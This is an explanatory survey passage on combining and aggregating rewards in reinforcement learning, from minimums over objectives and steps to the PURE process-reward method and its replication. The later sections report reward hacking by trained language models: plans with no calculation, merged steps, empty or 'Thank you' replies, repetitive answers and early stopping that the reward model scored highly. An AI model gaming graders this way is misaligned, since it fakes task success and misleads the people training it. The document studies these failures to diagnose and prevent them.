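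Other studies test the shape of the curve with a single reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses σ(z) without the logarithm, averaged over several reference responses. Like log σ(z), this limits the gain from very high scores, but it also flattens at very low ones. The slope of σ(z) falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to only 0.05 at z = −3, while the slope of log σ(z) rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A sum of plain sigmoids over several goals would therefore give little reward for improving a sub-objective that is failing badly.

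A transform that flattens at both ends can also stop training. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for training video generators, rewards them with the output of a model that distinguishes real from generated video. When that output was passed through a sigmoid, the rewards bunched near 0 or 1 and the advantages almost vanished. Raw scores worked better, with limits on the advantages to keep training stable.

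*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared four ways of turning a teacher model's judgement into a reward under GRPO: the probability p, log p, the raw score from which p is computed, and a yes-or-no verdict. Log p, the log-sigmoid of the raw score, did best, raising accuracy by 21.0 points on school mathematics and 5.7 on programming. The verdict gave the smallest average gain. This was a pilot with one run per version, and it optimised only one reward, so it did not test whether a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another.

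## Minimums over steps, episodes and averages

For a single response, the minimum of the assistant's three scores is one number. But a robot gets new scores at every step, and most policies produce different results on different runs. The designer must therefore decide whether to take the minimum before or after summing the scores over steps and averaging them over runs. These choices give different objectives, which can rank the same policies in opposite orders, though researchers call several of them "the minimum".

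### Four places to take the minimum

Let rᵢₜ be the score for sub-objective i at step t. Let Gᵢ be the total of those scores over one episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Leaving discounting aside, the four objectives are:

- Minimum at each step, E[ Σₜ minᵢ rᵢₜ ]: take the lowest score at every step, then add up the results.
- Minimum of episode totals, E[ minᵢ Gᵢ ]: add up the scores for each sub-objective, then take the lowest total.
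- Minimum of expected totals, minᵢ E[ Gᵢ ]: average each total over many episodes, then take the lowest average.
- Minimum over steps, E[ minₜ rₜ ]: give each step one score, then keep the lowest score in the episode.

The minimum over steps compares different moments, whereas the other three compare different goals.

Suppose a policy's scores on two sub-objectives are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The lower score is always 0, so the expected minimum is 0. But each score averages 0.5, so the minimum of the expectations is 0.5. The table extends the example to a two-step episode.

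| Policy | Minimum at each step | Minimum of episode totals | Minimum of expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn (1, 0), then (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Toss one coin and repeat the result | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Earn (0.4, 0.4) at each step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The minimum at each step favours the steady compromise, and the minimum of episode totals favours taking turns. The minimum of expected totals is the same for the first three policies, even though the third always neglects one goal for the whole episode.

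Where to take the minimum depends on whether success in one step or episode can make up for failure in another. If half of an assistant's responses are correct but dangerous and the other half are safe but wrong, correctness and safety both average 0.5, yet no user gets a good response. The designer should therefore take the minimum within each response. At a traffic light, one of two crossing roads is always waiting, so the minimum at each step would be 0 whatever the light did, and totals over an hour are a better measure. The minimum of expected totals makes sense when only long-run averages matter, as when many users share a network over many sessions.

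In long episodes, chance tends to even out, so the difference between the second and third objectives shrinks relative to the totals. With 100 independent coin tosses, the lower of the two totals averages 46, and the lower expected total is 50.

### What an ordinary reward function cannot express

An ordinary (Markovian) reward function assigns a number to each state and action regardless of what happened before. It can express the minimum at each step but not the minimum of expected totals, except in one special case noted earlier.

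Skalse and Abate derive that result from a more general theorem about rankings of policies that depend only on the expected totals. If an ordinary reward function reproduces such a ranking, so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. They compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

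A minimum of expected totals can't, in general, be expressed as an ordinary reward function. A policy that always earns (1, 0) has a lowest expected total of 0, and so does one that always earns (0, 1). Tossing a coin to choose between them gives expected totals of (0.5, 0.5), so the lowest is 0.5. Under an ordinary reward function, the value of the coin toss would be halfway between the values of the two policies, so it couldn't exceed both.

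The theorem also rules out some objectives that resemble conjunctions and gates, such as counting how many expected totals reach their thresholds, or maximising one expected total provided a second reaches a threshold. For example, a designer might want at least 95 percent of responses to be safe and, subject to that, as many as possible to be correct. Apart from trivial cases, no fixed reward per response ranks policies this way.

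These results, like the theorem on unhackable rewards, concern the whole ranking of policies. Making one chosen policy rank first is easier. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some ordinary reward function makes it the only optimal policy, though no such function can do this for a policy that chooses between actions at random. Skalse and Abate focus on rankings because training in complex environments seldom finds the optimum, so the order of the suboptimal policies matters too.

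Their intuitive explanation is that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This explanation applies better to the minimum of episode totals than to the minimum of expected totals. If the objective is the lower of the two totals in each episode, an agent that has earned (1, 0) should go for (0, 1) next. Fixed action probabilities are enough to maximise the lowest expected total.

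A designer can therefore handle episode totals by adding the running totals to the state and giving their minimum as the reward at the end of the episode. A language model's state already contains everything it has written, so a trainer can score a finished response by any rule. Running totals aren't enough to compute the minimum of expected totals, because expected totals also depend on what the policy does in other episodes.

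Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit for concave transforms. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the original reward isn't trivial, a designer can't write a per-step reward function whose total over an episode equals the logarithm or the negative exponential of the original total.

### Learning the weights

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for maximising the lowest expected total. It rests on the identity

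max over π of minₖ Jₖ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σ wₖJₖ(π),

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. For any fixed weights, the maximisation on the right is ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. The remaining task is to find the weights for which the best achievable sum is lowest.

Their example has one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With equal weights, the first two actions are worth 1.5 per step and the third is worth 1. Any other weights make one of the first two worth more than 1.5, so equal weights are the solution. But an ordinary learner with equal weights may always choose the first action, which earns nothing for the second goal. Tossing a coin between the first two actions earns an average of 1.5 per step for each goal.

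Park and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus of size α for randomness. The best policy then takes each of the first two actions with probability 1 / (2 + exp(−1/(2α))), which is 0.42 at α = 0.5 and 0.498 at α = 0.1. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and shifting weight towards the goal with the lowest total. Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weighting also raises the weight of a goal that lags.

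In this example, the learned policy fails one goal completely at almost every step. Only the action that earns (1, 1) serves both goals, and the policy takes it only because of the bonus. The method is therefore suitable for sharing a resource fairly over time, but not for making every response both correct and safe.

### The worst moment in an episode

The minimum over steps is suitable when one bad moment spoils the whole, just as the narrowest link limits the capacity of a route through a network. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show how to optimise it without changing the reward function or the state. Standard methods calculate the value of an episode recursively, as the present reward plus γ times the value of what follows, where γ is the discount factor. For a minimum, the recursion becomes

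value = min( present reward, γ × value of what follows ).

The same approach works for other quantities that a program can update one reward at a time, such as the maximum or the mean.

Taking the minimum over discounted positive rewards gives a flawless long episode a lower value than a flawless short one. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, the last reward counts as 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and becomes the minimum. If the rewards are negative, discounting makes late failures count less.

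The recursion for the minimum can also give the wrong answer when rewards are random. Suppose the present reward is 0.5 and the next is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The minimum is then 0 or 0.5, so it averages 0.25. Putting the average next reward into the recursion without discounting gives min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, twice the right answer. Tang and colleagues point out that an early method for maximising the highest reward had the corresponding error, and that later work corrected it by adding variables to the state.

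### A minimum over reasoning steps

In language-model training, the best-known minimum over steps is PURE, which Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Stop Summation*. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on reasoning steps that people had marked as right or wrong. They noticed that researchers often compare finished solutions by their lowest step scores, but that reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up.

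PURE defines a step's return, the quantity that training tries to raise, as the lowest score from that step onwards. Steps after the worst one get a return of zero because they didn't contribute to it. To implement this, the trainer replaces each score rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the future values as usual. As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score and the rest become zero, so the sum equals the minimum.

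For larger T, the transformed scores add up to an average that gives low scores more weight. Unlike the soft minimum defined earlier, this sum can fall when a score rises. With T = 0.1 and two steps scoring 0.2 and 0.33, the sum is 0.228. Raising the second score to 0.9 lowers the sum to 0.201.

The table follows a nine-step solution from Cheng and colleagues' training runs. The first three steps plan the solution, the other six carry it out, and the first error is at step 5. The returns leave out the baseline, and the last column uses the temperature from the main experiments.

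| Step | Score | Return under a sum | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

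Under the sum, the high scores for planning outweigh the later errors. Training makes the solution steps less likely but the planning steps more likely, even though the solution is wrong. Under the minimum, training makes every step less likely, including the four good ones at the start.

### Results with and without answer checks

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, each with a different reward. The first reward used only step scores, and the second gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The third combined the two, with answer checks on a random tenth of the problems. The table gives each model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

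| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checks | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum of step scores | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Minimum, plus 10 percent answer checks | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with step scores needed about 30 percent as many training steps as runs with answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. When step scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, with or without the answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30 percent, well below the untrained model's.

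The best result, 53.3 percent, depends heavily on one test. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the combined reward scored 82.5 percent and the other two rewards each scored 60. AMC23 seems to have only 40 problems, since most scores on it are multiples of 2.5, so the gap would be nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the three rewards averaged 45.3 to 46.0. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favours lucky results. However, the combined reward also led on the other two models, by 2.0 to 3.8 points.

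A sum can grow with the number of steps, and it lets good steps compensate for bad ones. A minimum does neither, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters. An average would stay within the range of a single score, as a minimum does, but would still let good steps compensate for bad ones. Cheng and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and got average accuracies of 42.8, 45.6 and 42.8 after 230 training steps with the combined reward. At a temperature of 1, the rule is much closer to an average, yet accuracy still ended above the untrained model's 38.6. Limiting the size of the return may therefore account for much of the stability.

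### Three kinds of hacking

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways policies exploited the step scores. In the first, the policy plans a solution but never carries it out. One response to a trigonometry problem lists seven steps, such as applying identities and combining results, without calculating anything. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to summing the step scores, which rewards planning even when the solution fails. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits taking the minimum score with preventing this exploit.

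Taking the minimum removes the reward for planning in a response that later makes a mistake. But if the policy stopped after the third step of the nine-step example, the lowest score would be 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. The plan alone would also score higher than a complete, correct solution in which the reward model gave one step 0.6. Under a sum, finishing correctly would earn more than stopping early.

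The second kind is a solution written as one very long step. The program separates steps at blank lines, so a policy can merge them by leaving the blank lines out. Cheng and colleagues trace this to an early version of the baseline, which subtracted the other responses' average score per step from each step. If the other responses each have ten steps and a minimum of 0.5, the baseline is 0.05 per step. A response with the same minimum then starts with an advantage of 0.45 if it has one step, 0 if it has ten, and −0.5 if it has twenty. Cheng and colleagues switched to a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

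The third kind is a response with no reasoning, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty line. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless remark can get a high score even if nothing follows it. Such responses appeared under the minimum in every experiment that used only step scores. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they began at training step 270.

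Adding answer checks delayed such failures but did not prevent others. In a run with doubled step rewards, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Repeating a good step doesn't lower a minimum. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports similar repetition with other step-scoring methods, with rewards rising as accuracy fell. It avoids this by tying each step's reward to the final outcome.

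### Why fewer steps score higher

A minimum over steps favours short responses even when the reward model is unbiased. If each step's score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected minimum of n scores is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one step and 1/11 for ten. The expected sum, n/2, rises with each added step, while the expected average stays at 1/2.

Some of this penalty is justified. If each step is independently correct with probability 0.95, a ten-step argument is free of errors only about 60 percent of the time. But the policy chooses the number of steps, so it can also raise its minimum without reasoning any better, by merging steps or by stopping before the difficult part. A minimum over sub-objectives doesn't create this incentive, because the designer fixes the number of sub-objectives.

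### A replication with different reward models

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE's code on the same three policy models, with three random seeds each. They compared two process reward models they had trained on the same solutions, one using human labels and the other using a language model's judgements about where the first error was.

With the human-labelled reward model, every policy model eventually hacked the reward under the minimum. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so within 50 updates. The policies wrote empty or nearly empty responses, which the reward model scored at about 0.65. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this, and the smallest model began hacking earlier with the checks than without them.

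The answer checks may have been too weak because a high minimum step score can make up for a wrong answer. Taking the minimum prevents one step from making up for another, but the trainer then adds the answer check to that minimum. A policy that stops solving problems altogether loses at most 0.1 per problem on average from the answer check. If an honest attempt's lowest step score averages less than 0.55, an empty response with a step score of 0.65 earns more in total.

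These results are much worse than those of Cheng and colleagues, but differences between the two studies could have contributed. Gadetsky and colleagues built their reward models from a general 14-billion-parameter model instead of a smaller one specialised in mathematics. They also used twice the learning rate in the runs with step scores alone.

Both mathematics models completed training with no sign of hacking when they used the reward model that learned without human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged about four points more on three benchmarks than it did with answer checks alone. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, began to hack after about 100 updates by writing one correct opening step and stopping. When asked for the sum of all n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and the reward model gave this response a score of 0.99. An incentive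 to stop early therefore seems to remain even with the corrected baseline.

To find the cause of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model the same way as the human-labelled one, but on labels from the unsupervised model. With this model, the policy no longer gave empty responses and instead wrote its whole solution as a single long step. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the pattern of labels, not on how the reward model learns from them.

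Another remedy is to use step scores only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a process reward plus an outcome reward. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 it reached with the outcome reward alone. It also reflected on its work more often than it did with the fixed weight.
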